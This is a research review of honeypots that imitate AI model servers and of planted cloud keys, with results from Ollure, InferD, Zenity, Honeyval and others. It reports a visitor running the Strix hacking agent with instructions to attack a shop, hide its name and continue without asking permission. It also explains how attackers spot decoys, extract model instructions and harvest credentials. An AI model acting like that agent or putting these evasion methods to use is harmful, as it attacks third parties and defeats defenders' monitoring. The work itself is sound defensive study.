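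GreyNoise judged the visitor who asked about states much more severely, as a professional building a list of targets. Its best evidence was the earlier activity of the visitor's two addresses. Its sensors had recorded them over four million times and had seen them try to exploit more than 200 known flaws. Someone who sends exploits to strangers' servers is unlikely to be just counting servers. But the addresses belong to hosting companies, which may rent the same address to successive customers, so this history is strong evidence only if the same customer sent both the exploits and the questions.

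GreyNoise also argued that nobody sends 80,000 requests without planning to use the results. That inference is weaker because the total depends on the number of decoys. A script that tried 73 models once a day on each of 100 decoys would send 80,300 requests in eleven days, and one person could set it up in an afternoon.

GreyNoise judged the visitor who asked harmless questions more harshly than the visitors who tried to exploit a flaw. This may well be right, but the judgment depends on who the visitors seemed to be, when what they did is usually the stronger evidence. A decoy shows visitors' actions much more clearly than their identities.

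The same prompts can be read in other ways, because people with different aims would send them. Didier Stevens, a volunteer incident handler at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found the question about states in his honeypot logs. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, took it as a search for open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them." Rudis thought a list of open models would also be valuable to brokers who sell access.

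### How Ollure imitates a server

The most detailed public record comes from Ollure, a decoy that Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark built and described in *OllamaDrama*. It doesn't use a language model, so it is cheap and fairly safe to run.

The low-interaction version reproduces the format of Ollama's replies and error messages. It always offers the same models, including llama3.1:70b, qwen3.6:35b and mistral:7b, and sends the same stock answer to every prompt. A request to delete a model gets a plausible reply but changes nothing.

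The medium-interaction version keeps a record of what each visitor has done. It groups requests into one session if they come from the same address with the same User-Agent (the label a program uses to identify itself) and no more than 30 minutes pass between them. For each session, it stores a list of models and which one is running.

The medium version also answers common prompts from a dictionary of prepared answers and uses pattern matching for two frequent types. It replies "hi" to prompts that say "Say hi", and it calculates the result when a prompt contains simple arithmetic. Elzer and colleagues chose these rules after seeing what early visitors sent.

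A program that does no real work answers too quickly, so Elzer and colleagues called each endpoint of a real Ollama server ten times and copied the delays. Ollure waits about 0.3 seconds for start-up and 2.1 to 2.9 seconds for processing a prompt. If the visitor asks for a model that isn't in memory, it adds 52 to 54 seconds, the time the real server took to switch models. Larger models take longer to download, up to 512 seconds for one with eight billion parameters. Most other replies take between 91 and 152 milliseconds.

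A careful visitor could still detect the medium version of Ollure because it keeps a separate list of models for each visitor, while a real server has one list for everyone. Someone who creates a model from one address and looks for it from another will not find it. Even changing the User-Agent starts a new session. The delays could also reveal the decoy. They come from one set of measurements and the code is public, so every unmodified copy will take just under a minute to switch models, whatever hardware it reports.

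Ollure does avoid one common mistake, which is offering too many services on one machine. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 machines in September 2025 and discarded about half as probable honeypots or otherwise suspicious, because each offered more than 45 services. In one Amazon network, over 70% of the machines had 49 services or more, while none at the hosting company Hetzner had more than 26. Ollure opens only the Ollama port, so it would probably have passed this test.

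### What visitors asked Ollure for

Elzer and colleagues ran four copies for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. They put one copy of each version in DigitalOcean's cloud in Frankfurt and another on their university's network. Together, the four copies recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

| Endpoint | Purpose | Requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| /api/tags | List the models | 102,795 | 979 |
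| /v1/models | List the models, in OpenAI's format | 60,949 | 203 |
| /api/generate | Answer a prompt | 52,994 | 1,013 |
| /api/version | Report the software version | 42,783 | 515 |
| /api/ps | List the models in memory | 16,477 | 348 |
| /api/show | Describe one model | 4,408 | 128 |
| /api/pull | Download a model | 3,832 | 45 |
| / | Confirm that Ollama is running | 3,429 | 1,072 |
| /api/chat | Continue a conversation | 2,841 | 174 |
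| /api/embed | Convert text to numbers | 228 | 9 |
| /api/create | Make a new model | 121 | 16 |
| /api/push | Upload a model elsewhere | 24 | 12 |
| /api/delete | Delete a model | 6 | 5 |
| /api/copy | Copy a model | 0 | 0 |

Requests for information made up 79.36% of the total, while 56,063 requests (19%) were to run a model and 3,983 (1.4%) were attempts to change the models. More than a third of all addresses sent a prompt to /api/generate, slightly more than read the list of models at /api/tags. Information requests still dominate the total because a few addresses read the lists thousands of times.

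The prompts were mostly tests. About 60% of those sent to /api/generate were arithmetic, such as 7 times 8. Others asked the model to repeat a number, reverse a random string of letters or name the capital of France. The 1,536 requests with random strings contained 1,531 different strings, so prepared answers cannot cover them. In /api/chat, 144 requests tested the model's memory by giving it a word and asking for it later.

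About 4,100 prompts were questions about the model or the machine, and some were attempts to extract passwords, file names or earlier users' conversations. Only 19 were requests for dangerous material, such as a recipe for methamphetamine. Another 172 requests included instructions to pose as kimi-k2.7-code or glm-5.2, which are more capable models, perhaps so that someone could pass off a cheap model as an expensive one.

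Hardly anyone asked for useful work. For example, only 51 prompts requested code. Ollure could not have satisfied anyone who wanted free computing power, so its log shows how such people test a server but not the long jobs that follow a successful test, where unauthorised use would be clearest.

### Attempts to change models

An attempt to alter someone else's server is better evidence of bad intent than a question about arithmetic, but about 2,300 of the 3,983 requests used a model name that looked like a test, such as "zz_nonexistent_model_probe_qq". On a real server, a request to download a model that doesn't exist changes nothing, and the visitor learns only whether the server accepts such requests from strangers.

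Another 501 pull requests named "abliterated" models, versions with weights altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. This suggests that the visitor wanted to use the server for a particular purpose, though the same decoys received very few harmful prompts. In 55 pull requests, the model name was a file path that led to files such as cloud credentials, private keys or the password file. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a stranger to request these, apart from unauthorised security testing.

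Some of the create requests were plainly for profit. Visitors tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software, and they used 27 requests to insert a notice of a security flaw with an appeal for a bitcoin donation. Five other requests created a character called Drakonchik, a small dragon with a soul, with instructions to recruit researchers for an organisation called Department Omega.

The push requests are the most relevant to weight theft. Elzer and colleagues recorded 24, and none of them named a real model. Fourteen gave an outside web address and the rest gave file paths, so these visitors were testing for flaws in Ollama rather than stealing weights. The models the decoys offered are free to download, so there was nothing worth stealing. A decoy that appeared to hold a company's private model would better test whether visitors steal weights when they can.

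A payload's destination also helps to distinguish testing from theft. One visitor, using a Russian internet provider, tried to reach internal services and created models named after supposedly known flaws, some of which don't exist. One of these models carried an instruction to send user data to attacker.example.com, where nobody could have received it because example.com is reserved for documentation. The rest of the session was intrusive, but that instruction looks like part of a test suite. The begging message, by contrast, contained an actual bitcoin address.

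### The simple decoy and the elaborate one

The two low-interaction decoys received 203,303 requests from 1,799 addresses, while the two medium-interaction decoys received 87,584 from 1,859. Elzer and colleagues link the low-interaction decoys' higher request count to automated retries. A script that is checking for the answer 56 and gets a stock sentence might well try again.

The figures by endpoint don't fit this explanation very well. Nearly all of the gap comes from requests for the software version and the list of models, which both kinds of decoy can answer properly. In the cloud, the simple decoy received twice as many requests to /api/generate as the elaborate one, but at the university the elaborate one received more. One address also sent 63,690 requests to a single low-interaction decoy, over a fifth of all the requests the project recorded. With only two decoys of each kind,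 a few persistent scripts could account for much of the difference.

The same caution applies to downloads. The medium-interaction decoy in the cloud received 3,593 of the 3,832 pull requests (requests to download a model), while the simpler decoy beside it received 144. But similar numbers of addresses sent these requests, 32 to the first decoy and 29 to the second. The first decoy's total was higher because a small number of addresses sent it far more requests.

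Elzer and colleagues also report that 65.72% of visitors returned to the same decoy, but they count any second request as a return, so a visitor who reads the list of models and tries one a few seconds later is counted as returning. The median was two requests per address on the low-interaction decoys and three on the medium-interaction ones, which suggests at most that visitors had slightly longer exchanges with the more realistic decoys.

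### From a list of models to a test prompt

A visitor who requests /api/tags from Ollure receives a list of models. The response suggests that the server is running Ollama without a password and that the machine is unusually powerful, because the list includes a model with 70 billion parameters, which needs tens of gigabytes of memory. Censys found that 87% of the models running on open servers took up less than ten gigabytes.

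The defender has learned almost nothing from this request. In their daily scans, Xu and colleagues sent each open server only this request and one for the software version. A similar project running throughout Ollure's 84 days would have sent each decoy 168 requests, and a defender could easily have mistaken the daily visits for an attacker's surveillance.

The visitor then chooses mistral:7b from the list and asks it to multiply 7 by 8 and reply with only the number. The question has one correct answer, so a script can check the reply. The low-interaction decoy sends its stock reply, and the script can rule out the server. The medium-interaction decoy waits a few seconds and returns 56. As far as the visitor can tell, the server is running a model that anyone can use. On a real server, the visitor could also use the timing figures to judge whether the machine is fast enough to be worth using.

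By this point the defender knows that the visitor wanted an answer from a model on somebody else's machine, something Xu and colleagues deliberately avoided requesting. A visitor who asks for mistral:7b has probably read the decoy's list of models, while one who asks for GPT-4o, as in the campaign GreyNoise reported, is working through a list prepared in advance. The defender could also connect different addresses by having each decoy offer one model with an invented name. A prompt for that model from a new address would mean the sender had seen the decoy's list or obtained it from someone who had.

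A prompt asking for a model's instructions doesn't prove that the sender is hostile. After removing suspected honeypots, Censys researchers sent two prompts to every model on the remaining 10,600 servers, asking about its purpose and its instructions. About 1,500 servers answered at least one. Censys published the results to warn owners, but an attacker looking for confidential instructions would have sent almost the same prompts.

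### Zenity's sensors and a disagreement over callbacks

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, saw much the same behaviour between 22 February and 3 June 2026. Its decoys imitated Ollama, LiteLLM (a gateway that holds the keys to many model providers), LangServe (which publishes AI applications as web services) and OpenClaw (which runs AI agents). They received about 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, to check whether a server was online or which version it ran. They also received about 31,000 requests for the list of models, from about 1,000 addresses, but only 446 prompts for a model to identify itself, from 57 addresses.

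Two addresses dominated the checks. One sent "Hi" to each of eight Ollama models 2,619 times, for a total of 20,952 requests. The other sent "hello" about 23,000 times across 31 models on a LiteLLM decoy while trying 40 different API keys, including the well-known default sk-1234. If Zenity counted both in its 60,000, as seems likely, they sent nearly three-quarters of those requests. Trying keys is better evidence of bad intent than any number of greetings, because the visitor is trying to get past authentication.

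Zenity concluded that the activity was probably a broad malicious campaign because of its volume, the lack of any verified innocent purpose, and existing warnings about nine of the ten busiest addresses on VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' verdicts. The lack of a verified innocent purpose is not evidence of malice, since nobody had verified a malicious purpose either. The warnings are stronger evidence, but security companies may have flagged some of those addresses for this kind of scanning, which would make the argument partly circular. The ten busiest addresses are also weak evidence about the other 1,400 or so.

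Zenity and GreyNoise came closest to direct disagreement over the callback test. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes a few dozen such requests from three addresses in March and April 2026. It acknowledges that researchers and bug bounty hunters often leave similar traces, but it concludes that the requests were hostile reconnaissance, citing VirusTotal warnings and the fact that one address was an exit point of the Tor anonymity network. However, researchers also use Tor, and many people share each exit, so a warning about that address may refer to any of them.

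The callback addresses had a distinctive form, with the word "rogue" in the middle, and Elzer and colleagues saw it again several months later. Either one group was still active or several people were using the same tool. Ollure couldn't show which, because it only imitates a download. The visitor's callback service never receives a call, so the server doesn't look exploitable, and the defender never sees what the visitor would have done next.

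### Addresses, people and later behaviour

Visitors are also hard to count. Of the addresses that contacted Ollure, 65.38% reached only one of the four decoys and 8.27% reached all four. A scanner that covers the whole internet from a single address should find all four. Elzer and colleagues suggest that there were few such scanners, or that large operations divided the work among many addresses. Some visitors may also have picked their targets from Shodan instead of scanning for themselves, which would explain why fewer than half of the addresses requested the main page.

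Because one operator can rent many addresses and several people can share one, the 2,793 addresses could belong to a few dozen operators or to more than two thousand. The three addresses in Zenity's callback study used 21 different User-Agents between them, so the medium version of Ollure would have recorded those visits as many separate sessions. A defender who blocks every address recorded by one decoy will miss most of the visitors to another decoy.

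A visitor's actions after the test are much better evidence of purpose. The security company Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM and other AI software for 90 days and described the results in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. Visitors asked a LiteLLM decoy to name its model, which a researcher might also do, but in the same sessions they searched the program's memory for the master key that controls the gateway.

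Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes sessions in which visitors' own work revealed their purposes even more clearly. Someone connected an autonomous hacking agent called Strix to one of Zenity's decoys and set it to attack a French online shop, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Other visitors used decoys as free computing power, including a group that had run out of credit with its paid provider and used the decoy as a backup.

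## InferD, a decoy that never runs a model

A fake model server has to answer like a model without giving visitors the free computing power that many of them want. Ollure does this with stock replies and a few simple rules, but it imitates only one program. Hammouchi and Lenzini, at the University of Luxembourg, built InferD to imitate fourteen services on a single principle they call "deception without inference", where inference means running a model. InferD logs each request without carrying it out, and takes every reply from a stock prepared in advance.

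### What happens to a request

When a visitor asks InferD's imitation of Ollama to complete a sentence, software shared by all fourteen services notes the sender's address and checks the request for suspicious content, such as embedded code or a file path that leads out of its folder. A small program that imitates Ollama then picks a reply from a pool and varies the request number, the token counts, the stated processing time and a few of the words. InferD sends the reply and logs the request.

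The pools hold 40 to 60 replies for text requests and 15 to 20 for lists of models. InferD answers requests to convert text into numbers with ready-made lists of the right length. It also sends a prepared reply to any request to download a model or run a command, and logs the action as attempted by the visitor.

InferD runs in a container, a package that isolates software from the rest of the machine. With the usual settings, the container system passes each connection through an intermediary, so every visitor appears to have the same internal address. This causes no error message, and an operator could collect data for weeks before noticing that the addresses are useless. To record visitors' true addresses, InferD uses the machine's network connection directly. Encrypted traffic still passes through a proxy on the same machine, which adds the visitor's address to each request. InferD accepts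 an added address only from that proxy, because a visitor could otherwise supply a false one.

### Blocking outbound connections

Some visitors try to make a server contact other machines, as the callback campaigns against Ollama did. A decoy that made those connections would become a relay for attacks. InferD's programs contain no function that fetches a web address supplied by a visitor, but any of them might have a bug, so Hammouchi and Lenzini added a second barrier.

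All the programs run under one user account, and the kernel drops every new connection that this account tries to open to another machine. It still allows connections within the machine and replies to visitors who have already connected. If a faulty imitation tried to fetch an attacker's file, the attempt would fail. An operator can add a fifteenth service under the same account without having to trust its code. But the rule covers only that account, and an intruder who gained administrator rights could remove it.

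### The case against a real model

Hammouchi and Lenzini reject putting a real model behind the decoy because a model costs money to run, varies in response time, gives different answers to the same question, and gives visitors something to manipulate.

The objection about time is weak, since real model servers also vary in speed. The objection about manipulation is much stronger. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a visitor who tried to attack a French shop by running the Strix agent on one of Zenity's decoys. The visitor's prompt was 140,000 characters long, claimed full authorisation and told the agent to keep its name out of its traffic. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt, but a decoy with a capable model and no such block might have planned an attack on a stranger's business at the defender's expense.

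Prepared replies are useless for any project, so the operator doesn't need to filter harmful requests. If the decoy ran a real model, a filter would have to detect harmful projects split into small, innocent-looking steps.

### Two surfaces, five kinds of visitor

InferD's services fall into two groups, which Hammouchi and Lenzini call surfaces. One group imitates nine programs that people install on their own machines, including Ollama, the LiteLLM gateway, and Jupyter, a tool for writing and running code. Visitors find these imitations by scanning for open ports. Some appear to have a known security flaw, so that attackers will send the code they use to exploit it.

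The other surface imitates commercial services. Three of its five interfaces follow the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini. The other two are for agents. One keeps track of a long task, and the other uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. These decoys are for visitors who already hold a key, so the operator mainly wants to learn where the key came from and what the visitor does with it.

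Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first visitors arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised it. In total, 2,342 addresses in 61 countries sent 24,192 requests. The table compares this traffic with the five classes of visitor that InferD was designed for.

| Expected visitor | Typical behaviour | What InferD recorded |
|---|---|---|
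| Indiscriminate scanner | Sends a few standard requests and leaves | 71% of addresses sent one request |
| Cataloguer | Asks for versions and lists of models | 64% of requests were for a model list or a main page |
| Key abuser | Presents a stolen or guessed key | No use of a planted key |
| Exploit operator | Sends code aimed at a particular flaw | 601 requests from three addresses |
| Automated agent | Makes a connected series of tool requests | No multi-step session |

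The match is loose, because a scanner and a cataloguer may send the same request. About 1,660 addresses sent a single request each, and together they account for only 7% of the total. The remaining 680 or so sent an average of 33 requests each.

Visitors to the fake Ollama server mostly named small models that run on a home graphics card, such as versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Hammouchi and Lenzini caution that people who look for Ollama servers already expect small models, so these requests are weak evidence of what attackers in general want. They describe the deployment as a test of the instrument, since one server over eight weeks cannot show how common each kind of visitor is.

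### A program that hunts for keys

The 601 requests went to the imitation of LiteLLM. The real LiteLLM gateway lets an administrator test an outside tool before connecting it. In one mode, the test starts whatever program the request specifies on the gateway's own machine. On a vulnerable gateway, a stranger who can reach this function can therefore run code.

Each request carried a program for collecting credentials. On a real gateway, it would have searched configuration files, folders where secrets are kept and the settings of running software. It looked for about 80 common names for keys and passwords, and could recognise about two dozen kinds of key by their format. It would then have tried to use the machine's cloud identity to open further stores of secrets.

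The program would have sent its findings back inside the reply to the visitor's request, disguised as the description of a tool. A defender who only watches for unexpected outbound connections would miss this. InferD's kernel rule would not have stopped it either, because the rule permits replies to visitors. InferD was protected because it never started the program and held no real keys.

Two versions of the program arrived three days apart. The later one contained everything in the earlier one, plus functions for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, which manages large groups of containers. The earlier version came from a Tunisian mobile network and the later one from two DigitalOcean addresses in Germany, but all three sources used the same unusual User-Agent. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that someone was actively developing the program, but they don't claim that one person sent both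 versions.

This is far better evidence of harmful intent than a request for a list of models, because people surveying the internet don't need to collect strangers' passwords. It is not evidence of theft, since there was nothing to steal. The 601 requests may also represent only one or two campaigns. Other decoys attracted similar attempts. Zenity recorded almost 3,000 attempts from more than 20 addresses to obtain a LiteLLM gateway's keys by a different method.

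InferD's check for suspicious content flagged all 601 requests without any prior knowledge of the program, because it looks for general signs such as encoded text and commands. It was less useful on the fake Jupyter server, where it flagged attempts to run code but InferD did not save the code, so nobody could analyse it.

### Unused keys and missing agents

InferD can recognise planted keys, and it puts a unique marker in some of its replies to anyone who uses one. If a marker turns up in a later request, the visitor has probably fed the reply to a model. During the eight weeks, nobody used a planted key and no marker came back.

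Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this result to their deployment. They had not put the keys where thieves look, so a thief had no way to find one. The count of zero therefore doesn't measure how often people use stolen keys. Other researchers who placed theirs in public view got a very different result.

The paper attributes the lack of agent sessions partly to the short observation period and single location, and partly to the design, because an agent capable of a long session can also ask a question that needs reasoning, notice the poor answer and leave. This is plausible, but the log cannot confirm it, because an agent that leaves early looks much like a scanner.

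Other decoys did record agents. On 19 and 20 March 2026, Zenity Labs received the Strix prompt, a request that listed 150 hacking tools, and 18 requests from someone using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Sysdig, a security company, captured an attacker's whole agent framework because the agent's model ran on a server the company could observe.

These agents were using the server as their model, while InferD's agent interfaces mainly wait for agents that come to use its tools. Hammouchi and Lenzini write that a single request from an agent reveals little, which is reasonable for an agent exploring a target. But an agent that uses the server as its model has to send its instructions, list of tools and the conversation so far with every request, because the server keeps no memory between requests. A decoy could record all of this from one request, even if its reply is so poor that the agent never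 returns.

A decoy without a model can also gather information about agents that attack it. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built an MCP server that appears to offer valuable credentials but first requires the visitor to name its model and write some text, such as a record of the change it wants to make. The agent does the writing, so the decoy doesn't need a model. In laboratory tests with 15 candidate models, the researchers identified the right model about 90% of the time from the stated name or, failing that, the style of the text. Adding such a task to InferD's MCP server might produce the longer sessions it lacked.

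### How a visitor can recognise InferD

Hammouchi and Lenzini list five signs that expose their decoy. The most basic is that it cannot reason, so a visitor who asks for 7 times 8 gets whatever response the pool supplies.

Repetition can also give InferD away. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect visitors to see repeated content once they have sent more requests than the pool has replies, but repeats are likely much sooner if InferD picks replies at random. With a pool of 50, a visitor has a better than even chance of seeing the same reply twice within nine requests. Changing a few words prevents an exact match, but the replies still resemble each other. The variation can also raise suspicion, because a real model will return 56 every time it is asked for 7 times 8, and a visitor to InferD may get a different sentence on each attempt.

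Anyone who sends InferD a prompt can recognize it as a decoy by how fast it replies. Its prepared text arrives in milliseconds, while a real model usually takes seconds to write an answer. Ollure copies the delays of a real server, but Hammouchi and Lenzini leave this for a later version of InferD. Until then, the processing time InferD reports may not match how quickly the reply arrived.

The connection may also reveal the decoy if the headers in a reply are in a different order from those of the company InferD imitates, or if the encryption certificate names a different organisation.

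Finally, the decoy never carries out a visitor's commands. For example, it never contacts a visitor's callback service. A missing callback is weak evidence of a decoy, because a secure server wouldn't make the call either, but it is stronger evidence when the server has just reported success.

The combination of services may be a sixth sign that InferD is a decoy. Few organisations run several competing model servers, a code notebook and imitations of three companies' commercial interfaces on a single machine. Operators could reduce this risk by switching on only services that are normally run together. Writing their own replies would also help, since a shared pool of replies would identify every copy of InferD, just as Conpot's default names identify Conpot.

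A real model would remove only some of these signs. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, that a model can write believable, varied content but cannot hide a machine's open ports or network behaviour. It can also report that it has created a file when no file exists.

### What a model adds to the disguise

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a language model helps a decoy. The decoys imitated 16 small web applications, including a calculator, a forum and a shopping cart. In one version, a language model received the application's specification and wrote every reply. A simpler version followed fixed rules.

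AI hacking agents then attacked the decoys. Each agent had a specific goal, such as deleting a database table, and could stop and report a honeypot. The same agents also attacked real versions of the applications, which showed how often they mistook a real system for a decoy.

The model-powered decoys received an average of 78.5 requests per attack, compared with 30.7 for the rule-based ones. The agents recognised 24% of the model-powered decoys and the great majority of the rule-based ones. One agent, Google's Gemini CLI, flagged real applications too often for its warnings to be useful. In one test it reported 33% of the decoys as honeypots, but also 26% of the real applications. If one server in ten were a decoy, a warning from this agent would raise the probability that a server was a decoy only from 10% to about 12%.

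Vero and colleagues also tried to make the decoys faster by storing and reusing replies. The table shows some of the results against Gemini CLI, including those for Trapster, an existing honeypot package. The last column gives the share of ordinary functions that the imitation performed correctly.

| Decoy | Recognised | Delay | Functions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash writes every reply | 38% | 2.5 s | 97% |
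| Gemini 3 Flash with stored replies | 59% | 2.5 s | 81% |
| DiffusionGemma writes every reply | 50% | 0.6 s | 89% |
| DiffusionGemma with stored replies | 79% | 0.2 s | 81% |
| Trapster with fixed rules | 97% | Under 0.001 s | 6% |

Reusing replies made both models easier to recognise. The agents often cited contradictions between answers, and a stored reply cannot reflect what the visitor has just done. InferD's pools have the same weakness wherever a visitor expects the server to remember something.

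The results don't transfer directly to fake model servers, though. The agents often cited slow replies as a reason for suspicion, which makes sense for a calculator, but a delay of several seconds is normal on a model server and would help the disguise. A decoy that ran a model for every scanner would also lose the cost advantage seen in the tests. The attacking agents spent on average 3.5 times as much as the model-powered decoys, but sending a prompt from a simple script costs almost nothing. Vero and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not represent large, untargeted attacks, which are most of what InferD received.

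*Honeyval* also does not address the objection about abuse. An attacker who wants to break into a shopping cart has little use for the model that imitates it, but a visitor to a fake model server wants a model to use. One compromise would be a small model that never writes more than a few words, which could answer most test questions but would be little use for real work.

### How many visitors would notice

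Hammouchi and Lenzini accept InferD's inability to reason because, they say, only "a small and identifiable minority of the traffic" tests for it. Their figures give this some support, since nearly two-thirds of the requests were for a list of models or a main page, which need no reasoning.

In the Ollure data published by Elzer and colleagues, prompts that ask for a sum, a repetition or a reversed string make up 13% of all requests but 73% of the prompts sent to /api/generate. A script can check the answers to all of these.

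Elzer and colleagues do not report how many of the addresses that sent such prompts asked a question with a checkable answer, and those visitors may not all have looked at the reply. On the decoys that returned a stock sentence, 63% of visitors sent more than one request, compared with 69% on those that could do sums. If a wrong answer drove most visitors away, the gap would probably be wider.

Hammouchi and Lenzini's further claim that this weakness matters only with the most capable adversaries is harder to accept, because sending a sum and checking the answer takes a few lines of code. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) describes a criminal service that checks the quality of a server's answers before selling access to it. Attackers can also learn from one another how to spot decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test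 in which a hacking agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed what to look for, and 19% when they did not.

Some valuable visitors use an easier test. According to Zenity Labs, people who want to run an agent on someone else's server typically send "hello" first and the full instructions afterwards. Greetings made up 1,741 of the 2,841 chat requests to Ollure. A prepared reply can pass this test, so the visitor may reveal the agent's purpose before noticing the deception.

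The claim is fair for traffic as a whole, most of which contains no prompt, but it is probably wrong for visitors who send one. Those are the visitors whose next step the defender most wants to see. Rules like Ollure's, extended to reverse strings, could handle most of their prompts without running a model. This would break InferD's rule against computing anything from a visitor's input, but the kernel would still block outbound connections if the code had a flaw.

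### Visitors who don't know whose server it is

Hammouchi and Lenzini regard passive deception as ethical if the operator does not attack anyone, lure people into acts they would otherwise avoid, or let the decoy serve as a relay. InferD's design largely meets these conditions because it only accepts incoming connections and cannot open outgoing ones. They also argue that the deception does not harm anyone who isn't already scanning or gaining unauthorised access.

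A case that Ullrich (2026) describes in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* casts doubt on that last point. A colleague ran a fake Ollama server, and after strangers discovered it, other people began asking it for models it did not offer. Ullrich's explanation is that someone had found the server and advertised it to customers as a much better model. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* adds that the decoy received a genuine coding session, including the history of the work and the contents of file listings.

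If Ullrich is right, the user may have been a customer who didn't know the server belonged to someone else. They could waste time on meaningless replies and expose private work to a stranger. InferD's firewall can't prevent this, because the user sends the work voluntarily.

The operator then has to decide what to keep. Elzer and colleagues disguised the source addresses before publishing their data, but prompts can still reveal who sent them. Zenity Labs traced the Codex user to an anonymous GitHub account through a name the software had included in a request. Operators who find a real person's work in their logs can delete the content and keep only the time, the type of request and the model requested.

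A visitor may be innocent, which is also a reason for a decoy to stay passive. Pasquini and colleagues describe honeypots that retaliate by running code on the attacker's machine, and note that this can amount to hacking back. If a reseller had sold access to the decoy, the code might run on the computer of a customer the reseller had deceived.

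## Planted credentials and the trade in stolen access

Nobody used the keys that InferD could recognise, because Hammouchi and Lenzini had not left them where a thief would look. Other researchers left keys in such places and watched strangers take them, test them and try to run paid models with them.

### How a planted key works

A fake credential is easy to make because a real one is a string of random-looking characters. But a fake one fails at once, and the defender never learns that anyone tried it. Defenders therefore usually plant a working credential for an identity with no permissions.

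In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes a set of planted keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Each key belongs to a role (an identity with its own permissions) whose attached policy denies every action. When someone tries to use a key, AWS refuses the request and records the sender's address, the time and the action. The security company Tracebit then sends an alert.

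The only request that succeeds is asking AWS which account the key belongs to. Thieves often start with this request, and AWS answers even if the role may do nothing else, which makes the key look genuine. The first serious request can give the decoy away, although hrbrmstr says a thief can't tell a planted key from a real one. AWS refuses that request and names the policy responsible, "legacyOwnerAccess-DenyAll". A careful thief might then wonder why anyone would keep such a role, but the alert has already gone out.

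Many programs keep their settings, and often their passwords, in a file called .env, which a badly configured web server will send to anyone who requests it. This file is a natural place for a planted key, as is a model gateway such as LiteLLM. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a real gateway in which malicious code read the running program's settings and picked out provider keys, the gateway's master key and database logins. The code would probably have taken a planted key stored among them too.

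Planting the key on a real server also gets past a check that many decoys would fail. NadMesh is a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that searches AI services for cloud keys. *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it blacklists any machine that receives ten infection attempts without returning a result. A decoy that never runs a visitor's code will soon be blacklisted, but on a real server the malware would run normally and collect the planted key.

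### Why using a key is stronger evidence than a scan

A request for a .env file proves little, since a program may request one from every server and discard what it gets. To use a key from the file, someone has to extract it and sign a request to AWS under another person's identity. Even then, a researcher might only be asking AWS who owns the leaked key in order to warn them. Running a model is much harder to excuse because it spends the owner's money.

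In an experiment summarised in OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, researchers left an MCP server open without a password from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them used the MCP protocol, and 24 exploited the server, running 628 shell commands and looking up secrets 248 times. Three stolen credentials later appeared in requests to AWS, two of them in attempts to run models.

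A defender would report a thousand attackers by counting contacts, but only three thefts by counting used keys. Three is a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who took a key and kept it for later, or recognised it as bait.

Security companies call the use of stolen access to run models "LLMjacking". For Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers posted valid AWS keys on public platforms. Bots found the keys, checked their permissions and tried to run models. Placement therefore explains much of InferD's count of zero.

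### The GrokBot thefts

Glenn Thorpe and hrbrmstr run a small group of decoys. In the summer of 2026 they added .env files containing Tracebit's keys. Between 29 August and 3 September, strangers took 53 of them, or 52 by another count in the same article.

| Date | Source of the requests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | Google Cloud machine in Tokyo | Took 17 sets of keys and, within ten seconds, began 19 attempts to run a model |
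| 30 August | Another Google Cloud address | Repeated the search for keys |
| 1 and 2 September | Google Cloud addresses | Further runs of the same search |
| 3 September | Google Cloud machine in Brussels | Tried to run a model once, ten seconds after taking a key |
| 3 September | Rented machines at AWS | Made 34 calls in one second, checking limits for sending e-mail and text messages |

The model requests went to Amazon Bedrock, a paid service that runs models from several developers. All of them were for Nova Micro, the cheapest of Amazon's Nova models and one poorly suited to difficult work. The caller may have been testing keys before selling them, looking for cheap computing power, or finding out what else each key allowed. AWS refused every request, so the log cannot show which of these the caller was doing.

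The e-mail and text-message checks came from a separate operator, which hrbrmstr connects with a known campaign called Bucklog. This operator used different IP addresses from the thieves, so a list of addresses could not link the use of a key to its theft. A defender can still make that link if the decoy gives every visitor a different key.

Several details link the Google Cloud runs. Each began by requesting a made-up path, "__aws_leak_probe_" followed by a random code. hrbrmstr calls this a canary detector, presumably because a server that returns credentials for a meaningless path is likely to be a decoy. The script then worked through a list of places where developers keep keys, including the settings files of the coding tools Claude, Cursor and Aider.

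As it searched, the script changed its User-Agent between 43 and 473 times per run. Many of these imitated AI companies' web crawlers, and every run included xAI's GrokBot. This could get past a site that admits well-known crawlers by name. It fails if the site checks the IP address, since xAI publishes GrokBot's addresses and these requests came from Google's cloud.

This evidence identifies a tool more reliably than a person. The unusual probe and the repeated choice of Nova Micro make a common origin likely, but that origin could be a program that somebody sold or gave away, and several people could be running it from rented Google machines. hrbrmstr acknowledges being unable to tell one operator from several who share software.

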